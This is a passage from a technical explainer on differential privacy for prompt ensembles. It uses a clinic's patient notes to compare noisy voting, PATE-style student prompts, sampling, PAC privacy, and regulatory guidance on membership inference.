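For averages, the proved guarantees improve slowly with more data. Bhaskar and colleagues show that an exact sum over n independent records has an ε on the order of (ln n)/n^(1/6) and a δ on the order of 1/√n. If we ignore the unknown constants, a million records give an ε of 1.4 and a δ of 0.001, which is a thousand times larger than 1/n. The records must also be numbers, or be convertible to numbers, and have smooth distributions. Nobody has shown that a prompt's answers meet these conditions.

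One result covers several queries on unchanging data. It applies to up to n^(1/5) weighted sums of n normally distributed records, provided the sums differ enough from one another. For a million records, that is 15 queries.

Their more general solution is to replace much of the data between queries. The ε and δ values add up if each query would still be private after the attacker learned a fixed share of its records, and no more than that share comes from earlier queries. The clinic would have to relabel and replace a large part of its notes between queries.

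#### The intrinsic privacy of bagging

Liu, Jia and Gong (2020), in *On the Intrinsic Differential Privacy of Bagging*, proved that the random sampling in bagging satisfies differential privacy without any added noise. Suppose the developer has n records and draws k different records for each of N models, with no overlap. Then

ε = ln((n + 1)/(n + 1 − N·k)) and δ = N·k/n.

The proof works for any way of turning records into a model, including putting them in prompts. If the clinic draws 64 notes at random from a pool of 6,400 and puts them in 16 prompts, both ε and δ are about 0.01. If it has only 64 notes and uses them all, δ is 1.

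This guarantee comes from the 99% chance that a given note isn't in any prompt, not from averaging or voting, and it would still hold if the clinic published the 64 notes it drew. Adding prompts weakens the guarantee because the clinic then uses more of the pool, even though it also dilutes each note's influence on the combined output.

Liu and colleagues also proved that reducing δ requires an assumption about how the models use their records. For any smaller δ, bagging with some learning method fails to be differentially private at every ε. A prompt is close to this worst case because it contains its records word for word.

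They acknowledge that their result is weak. Because δ is always at least 1/n, they place it among the "just a few" guarantees, which protect most records but may expose a few. This weakness matters for their comparison with DP-SGD, the standard way to train neural networks with differential privacy. At ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.18 on CIFAR-10 photographs, bagging was 79.6% accurate and DP-SGD 30.6%. But the "ensemble" here was one model trained on a random sample of 10,000 images, and a guarantee with δ = 0.18 would still be met if the developer published that whole sample.

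To keep the guarantee, a clinic must draw its notes once and reuse them, because if it drew new notes for every query, most patients would eventually be in a prompt. It also can't select the most accurate prompts afterwards, as Duan and colleagues did, because that choice would depend on the notes themselves.

#### PAC privacy

Xiao and Devadas define PAC privacy by the attacker's chance of success. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory. They assume the attacker knows the system and the distribution the data come from. A system is PAC private if no such attacker can achieve a stated goal, such as telling whether a record is in the data, with more than a stated probability.

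The proof uses *mutual information*, which measures how much the output reveals about the data. If the attacker starts with a 50% chance of guessing membership correctly, and the output reveals at most B units (nats) of information, the success rate p after seeing the output must satisfy

p · ln(2p) + (1 − p) · ln(2(1 − p)) ≤ B.

For B = 1/16, p can be at most 67.5%. For B = 1/1,024, it can be at most 52.2%.

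Unlike noiseless privacy, this method normally adds noise, because exact outputs can reveal the whole selection, as in the example with 1, 2, 4 and 8. The noise depends on how much the output varies from one random selection of records to another. A developer can measure this variation by running the system many times, without having to work out the sensitivity.

In the illustrative model with 16 prompts, the averaged probability has a standard deviation of about 0.025 across selections of notes. To keep B at 1/16 for one answer, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.07. To keep B at 1/1,024, the noise needs a standard deviation of 0.57, which would make the probability useless.

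Labels can work much better. In *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026) prepared 128 subsets of a training set, with each record in exactly half of them, and trained a model on each subset. They picked one model at random and kept the choice secret. For each query, the server runs all 128 models and adds noise to the secret model's label, with more noise the more the models disagree and almost none when they all agree.

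The server also tracks what an ideal attacker would have worked out so far about which subset is the secret, and adjusts the noise accordingly. Zhu and colleagues proved that, with this adjustment, the total information revealed is at most the sum of the per-query limits, even if the attacker bases each query on earlier answers. *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025) describes such sums as conservative, so the true leakage may be smaller.

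On CIFAR-10, the system was 87.8% accurate, compared with 95.8% for a model trained on half the data without noise. It limited membership attacks to a success rate of 51.08% after a million queries. The researchers compare this limit to that of differential privacy with ε = 0.04, but the comparison covers only the attack limit and doesn't make the system differentially private.

They also ran the best possible test for membership on the answers to ordinary queries. With a looser limit per query, the test was 74% accurate after 100,000 queries and had identified every member and non-member by 600,000. Leakage too small to notice in one answer can therefore add up over many answers to reveal who is a member.

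The guarantee assumes that the attacker may know all 128 subsets but not which one is secret. Outside knowledge could quickly undermine it, because each record is in half of the subsets, so learning whether one record is in the secret subset rules out about half of the remaining candidates. A former employee who knew the subsets and remembered whether each of ten notes was in the secret one could usually identify that subset, and therefore all its other members, without sending a query.

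None of these papers tests its guarantee on prompt ensembles, and Zhu and colleagues list language models as future work. Applying their method to prompt ensembles would require no training, since the clinic could write 128 candidate ensembles from a larger pool of notes. But with 16 prompts in each ensemble, every query would take 2,048 model runs, and half of the labelled notes would go unused.

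## Adding noise for a guarantee, and the case for doing without

The clinic's ensemble already limits each note to one vote in 16. *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (2017) describes as informal the argument that no single record can sway most of the models. To make the ensemble provably differentially private, the server also has to add random noise to the vote counts before it picks the winner.

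### One noisy vote

Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, introduced this method as PATE. They split the private data into disjoint parts and train a "teacher" network on each part. To label an input, they count the teachers' votes, add noise to each label's count and return only the label with the highest noisy count.

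The noise follows a Laplace distribution, symmetric around zero, with a scale b that sets its typical size. Replacing one private example moves at most one vote, which lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1. Each answer is then differentially private with ε = 2/b and δ = 0, so a scale of 2 gives ε = 1.

If there are two labels and the winner leads by m votes, the noise reverses the result with probability

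((2 + m/b) ÷ 4) · e^(−m/b).

For a 6–2 vote and b = 2, m/b is 2, so the probability is e^(−2), or 13.5%. The table shows how quickly the probability falls as more prompts vote with the same three-to-one split.

| Vote | Lead | Chance that the noise reverses it at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6–2 | 4 | 13.5% |
| 12–4 | 8 | 2.7% |
| 24–8 | 16 | 0.08% |
| 36–12 | 24 | 0.002% |

The amount of noise doesn't depend on the number of prompts, so it tends to distort the output of a large ensemble much less than that of a small one.

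The noise also protects against the insurer's direct question, where the vote is 15–1 for "routine" with the 38-year-old's note and 16–0 without it. With noise of scale 2, "urgent" wins 0.21% of the time with the note and 0.08% without it. The ratio is about 2.4, just under the limit of e (about 2.7). The insurer learns almost nothing from one answer, even if it knows all the other notes.

### How queries use up the budget

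Each answer reveals a little more, so a developer sets a limit on the total ε, called the privacy budget. Under the simplest rule, 1,000 answers at ε = 1 add up to ε = 1,000. Papernot and colleagues give a better bound for T votes, at the price of a small δ:

ε = 4T/b² + (2/b) · √(2T · ln(1/δ)).

For a total ε of 1 over 1,000 queries, with δ at one in a million, the clinic would need noise with a scale of about 344. Even a unanimous vote among its 16 prompts would then come out right only 51% of the time. Raising that to 99% would take about 1,800 prompts.

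When a strong majority of teachers agree, each answer adds less privacy loss, because the noise will hardly ever change the result whichever way one teacher votes. With 250 teachers on handwritten digits and a noise scale of 20, each answer adds a privacy loss of 0.1, so the total for 100 answers is 10 by simple addition and 5.8 by the formula above. (The paper's experiments section gives 0.05 per answer, but its theorem gives 0.1.) Taking account of how strongly the teachers agreed reduced the total to 2.04. That figure depends on the private data, so publishing it also reveals something about the data. Papernot and colleagues explain how to protect it with more noise, but they report the unprotected values.

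*Private Prediction via Shrinkage* (2026) builds on a related idea, where the server uses a noisy test to find close votes and uses its budget only on those. This works well for ordinary customers, but an attacker who looks for queries that split the vote would use up the budget much faster.

### Spending the budget once

PATE's teachers label a fixed number of public inputs, and a new "student" network learns from those labels. Customers query only the student, so the privacy loss doesn't grow with the number of queries they make. On the digits, the student was 98.0% accurate, compared with 99.2% for a network trained on all the private data without protection.

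Duan and colleagues adapted this to prompts in PromptPATE. Their teachers are 200 prompts with one private example each, and the public inputs are up to 500 unlabelled texts. They use a version of the noisy vote from *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018), which rejects inputs on which the teachers disagree too much. The check for disagreement is also noisy, which avoids the problem with refusing close votes described in the previous section. They then choose the best newly labelled text as the example for a single student prompt. They test the candidates on other newly labelled texts, because testing them on private data would weaken the privacy guarantee.

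On film reviews, the student prompt was 87.2% accurate with ε = 0.187, even though the public texts came from a different review site. The same GPT-3 model scored 76.3% with no examples, and the teachers scored 90.0% without noise. On trec, the question-sorting task, the student prompt was 52.8% accurate with public questions from the same dataset, compared with 57.6% for the noise-free teachers. The teachers mostly agreed, which kept ε low. They probably agreed because they were all the same language model with different prompts.

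The clinic could do this on a small scale by putting each of its 64 notes in a separate prompt and taking a vote on the label for each of four invented notes. With a total budget of ε = 1, each vote can use 0.25, which requires noise with a scale of 8. A 48–16 vote would come out wrong 2.7% of the time, so all four labels would be right about 89% of the time. The clinic could then put the four invented notes in one prompt and answer any number of queries without using the real notes again. Each query would take one model run instead of 16. If the clinic's doctors can label invented notes reliably, it may not need the private notes at all.

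Other methods also add noise only during preparation. TabPATE, by Wahdany and colleagues, does so for tables, and generates its own rows for the teachers to label when no public data exist. *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models* (Bhusal, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) combines a model's outputs on private records one token at a time to write synthetic text with a privacy guarantee. *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) summarises hundreds of image-and-text examples in the model's internal activations and adds noise once. Customers of commercial models usually cannot access those activations.

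### Random sampling and retrieval

In *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, Wu, Panda and colleagues (2023) kept using the private examples and added noise to every answer. For each query, their server draws a random sample of examples, divides it among ten prompts of four examples each, and adds Gaussian noise to the votes. The table shows accuracy with an early GPT-3 model, where ε covers a total of 10,000 queries.

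| Task | No examples | One four-example prompt | Ten prompts, no noise | Ten prompts, ε = 1 | Ten prompts, ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (sst2) | 86.6% | 91.9% | 92.9% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| News (agnews) | 52.6% | 68.8% | 82.2% | 75.5% | 81.0% |
| Questions (trec) | 23.0% | 27.0% | 26.3% | 24.5% | 26.4% |

At ε = 3, the noise barely reduced the quality of the answers, thanks to random sampling. If a server includes each example with probability q, the privacy loss per answer falls from ε to roughly qε, because an attacker can't tell whether the example was in any prompt for that query. With a pool of 8,000 examples and 40 per query, q is 0.5%. The clinic has only 64 notes, so drawing 40 would reduce the privacy loss by no more than about a third.

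A server that retrieves the examples most similar to the query loses this protection, because the attacker's query determines which examples are used, rather than secret random sampling. Each use therefore incurs the full privacy loss ε.

Koskela, Kulkarni and Zumot (2025), in *Differentially Private In-Context Learning with Nearest Neighbor Search*, accept this loss and give each example its own privacy budget. An example's budget shrinks only when the server uses that example, and the server drops the example when its budget runs out. In their classification experiments, each example could be used once. Under that limit, a query with ten prompts of four notes each would use 40 of the clinic's 64 notes, leaving too few for a second query. The server could reuse notes if each answer used less of their budgets, but those answers would need more noise.

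Similar examples are also more useful than random ones, so the vote can stay accurate with more noise. Retrieval beat random sampling on news and question classification and did better overall on document questions. On TREC, retrieval became less accurate as ε approached 0.5, where the noise had a standard deviation of about 10, the same as the total number of votes. The proof requires that replacing one record changes at most one retrieved example. An exhaustive search meets this condition, but Koskela and colleagues leave faster approximate searches to later work.

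Long answers also use up the privacy budget, because a server that votes on every token spends some of the budget on each one. As *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out, each published token also becomes part of the input for the next. Wu and colleagues instead use the free-text voting described earlier, and protect the step that lists the most frequent words. Replacing one example can change each word's count by at most 1. If the lowest count on the list is more than 2 above the highest count off it, replacing any one example would leave the list the same, so the server can publish it unchanged. The server has to add noise when it tests whether the gap is that large.

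This method scored 59.9 at ε = 1 on questions about scanned documents, measured by word overlap with the correct answer. It scored 62.4 without noise, and an ordinary prompt with one example scored 50.7. These figures are for 100 prompts and a budget for 100 queries.

### What a guarantee costs now

Wu and colleagues had thousands of examples, but many developers have fewer than ten. Romijnders, Derakhshani and colleagues (2026), in *Private PoEtry*, designed a method for that case. A vote treats a prompt that gives "urgent" a probability of 0.55 the same as one that gives it 0.95. Their method keeps the probabilities:

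1. The server runs the query once with each private example alone in the prompt.
2. For each label, it takes the logarithm of the probability and raises any value below −2 to −2. One example can then change a label's total by at most 2.
3. It adds the logarithms across the prompts, which amounts to multiplying the probabilities.
4. It picks a label at random, with chances proportional to e^(ε · total/4).

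The paper's formal definition of the second step sets values below −2 to zero, which would make a very unlikely label look certain. Its other descriptions of the step match the version given here.

The table gives accuracies for the open model Qwen3-4B, with ε = 4 for the private methods. DBpedia is a set of encyclopedia entries in 14 classes.

| Method | AGNews | DBpedia | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|
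| No examples | 65.4% | 71.2% | 68.4% |
| Noisy voting, 8 examples | 65.5% | 46.3% | 52.4% |
| Clipped probabilities, 8 examples | 86.3% | 87.3% | 78.9% |
| Ordinary prompt, 8 examples, no privacy | 87.5% | 89.9% | 80.5% |
| Noisy voting, 25 examples | 85.3% | 85.7% | 76.7% |
| Clipped probabilities, 25 examples | 87.0% | 88.0% | 78.8% |

With eight examples, noisy voting did no better on the news task than a prompt with no examples, and it did much worse than that on the other two tasks. The new method came within three percentage points of an ordinary prompt on all three.

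The result for noisy voting is surprisingly poor. At ε = 4, Laplace noise has a scale of 0.5 and would reverse a 6–2 vote less than once in 1,000 times. Either the one-example prompts often produced different answers, or the Gaussian noise in this baseline was larger than a single answer requires. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence about noisy voting in general than it appears in the table.

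The ε in these experiments also covers only one answer. Under the simple rule, ten answers at ε = 4 add up to ε = 40, whereas Wu and colleagues' ε covered 10,000 answers. Even for a single answer, ε = 4 allows an attack AUROC of up to 0.98, so the guarantee that accompanies the near-perfect accuracy rules out very little.

At ε = 1, accuracy can fall much more. In one test, a model had to learn invented names for pictures, so its existing knowledge didn't help. With eight examples, Qwen's image model was right 89.1% of the time with an ordinary prompt, 82.7% when the server combined clipped probabilities without noise, and 53.7% with ε = 1. (The appendix gives 77.6% for what seems to be the same setting.) Another model's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 88.5%.

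Romijnders and colleagues also ran a membership attack with 20 private examples. At ε = 1, the attack's AUROC fell from 0.600 to 0.529 on AGNews and from 0.939 to 0.535 on GSM8k, a set of school math problems. But the unprotected baseline was ordinary prompting rather than an ensemble without noise, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the noise. The attack also used probabilities as its score, although the private system returns only a randomly chosen label. Splitting the examples and clipping the probabilities may therefore account for most of the drop.

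### The case for doing without a proof

Accuracy is the most practical reason to leave out the noise. If the clinic used noisy voting with 16 prompts to answer 1,000 queries at a total ε of 1, the answers would be close to coin tosses. It could raise ε until the answers became useful, but the guarantee would mean little. Without noise, the clinic keeps the ensemble's full accuracy and can answer as many queries as it likes.

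The bounds are also pessimistic. Papernot and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes changing one example could change a teacher in any way. Real attackers usually know less than the definition allows, and *ContextLeak* found less leakage from larger ensembles even without added noise. A system with a poor ε, or none, may therefore still resist practical attacks.

Defenders of empirical protection can also point to encryption. Nobody has proved that the widely used cipher AES is secure. Engineers came to trust it because skilled people had spent years publicly trying to break it. On this view, a prompt ensemble could earn trust the same way, by surviving attacks.

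This comparison supports trusting a system without a proof, but there isn't enough evidence yet to trust prompt ensembles that way. AES is one fixed, published design, so every failed attack adds to the evidence about the same system. Each prompt ensemble has its own model, examples and rules for what it returns, so testing one provides only a little evidence about another. Researchers have attacked prompt ensembles for only a few years, mostly with methods built for single prompts.

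A cipher also has to withstand an attacker who knows everything about it except a secret key. An ensemble without noise has no such key, and it can reveal that a note was in its prompts if the server returns exact averages or vote counts. Cryptographers wouldn't accept a cipher with such a known weakness. The comparison is fairer for a server that returns only labels and never varies its answers, but hardly anyone has attacked one.

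### A little noise as the alternative

Adding a little noise can help protect privacy even without a meaningful formal guarantee. Aerni and colleagues also compared the five unproven defences they re-examined with DP-SGD, which limits how much each example can influence a training step and then adds noise. They used so little noise that the formal guarantee was meaningless, and tuned DP-SGD to reach at least 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as the five defences. Against strong attacks on the most exposed images, DP-SGD protected privacy better than all five.

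The original evaluations of those defences had not shown this because they compared the defences with versions of DP-SGD that were less than 80% accurate. That made it seem that a useful model required giving up the proof. In a fair comparison, the defences were no more accurate or private than DP-SGD, which needed about as much computation as the least demanding of them.

These were image classifiers, and none of the five defences was a prompt ensemble. Nobody has run the same comparison for prompts, though it would be easy because adding noise to a vote requires no training. A developer who wants to leave out the noise should first check how much a small amount would reduce accuracy. If 48 prompts usually split 36–12 or better, noise of scale 2 changes almost no answers.

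Whether a little noise helps depends on what the server returns. If it publishes vote counts, noise of scale 2 hides a single vote from an attacker who asks once. If it returns only a label and always gives the same answer, adding noise can increase leakage, because repeated queries can then reveal the counts. A server that adds noise must therefore also limit queries. It is usually safest to use a fixed budget to create a student prompt and keep the private prompts away from customers.

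### What official guidance accepts as evidence

In March 2025, the US agency NIST published the final version of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, Special Publication 800-226 (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025). The guidelines describe the factors to consider when assessing a differentially private system and common mistakes in putting the mathematics into practice. They start from a claimed guarantee. An ensemble without noise has no such guarantee to check, and good results in tests against attacks can't substitute for one.

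European guidance leaves more room for tests. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024), the board of the EU's data protection authorities, addressed the broader question of when an AI model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The chance of extracting personal data from the model and the chance of obtaining them through queries must both be "insignificant". The assessment must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use, and national authorities decide case by case.

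The opinion doesn't require differential privacy. According to an EDPB presentation (2025), relevant evidence includes the measures taken in designing the model, audits, and tests of its resistance to attacks, including membership inference. *How Anonymous Is Your AI Model* (2024), a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, lists differential privacy as one possible measure and says the tests should cover widely known, state-of-the-art attacks. An AUROC from one simple attack would fall well short of that. Results from attacks designed for the ensemble, including results for the most exposed patients, would be more convincing.

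The opinion also fits the clinic's case only loosely, because it deals with data used to develop a model, while the clinic's notes appear word for word in the prompts. Even if averaging or noise kept customers from learning anything from the answers, the clinic would still be storing patient records and sending them to the model's provider with every query.

### How to describe an ensemble without noise

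The clinic can truthfully say that it spreads the notes over 16 prompts, that each patient's notes are in only one, and that this limits how much any patient can change an averaged answer. It can also report its test results. It shouldn't call the service differentially private or anonymous on that basis, say that membership inference is impossible, or convert an AUROC into an ε. "Privacy-preserving" is risky without an explanation, because many readers will take it to mean a guarantee.

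With invented test results, an honest description might read:

> The service combines the answers of 16 prompts and returns only a label. Each patient's notes are in at most one prompt. In our tests, the strongest attack identified 2 of 64 patients while wrongly flagging 1% of other people. The true share of patients it can identify could be as high as 11%. The service is not differentially private, and a better attack could identify more patients.

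If the clinic changes the model or the notes, or starts to return probabilities, it has to run the tests again because the old results no longer apply to the service.
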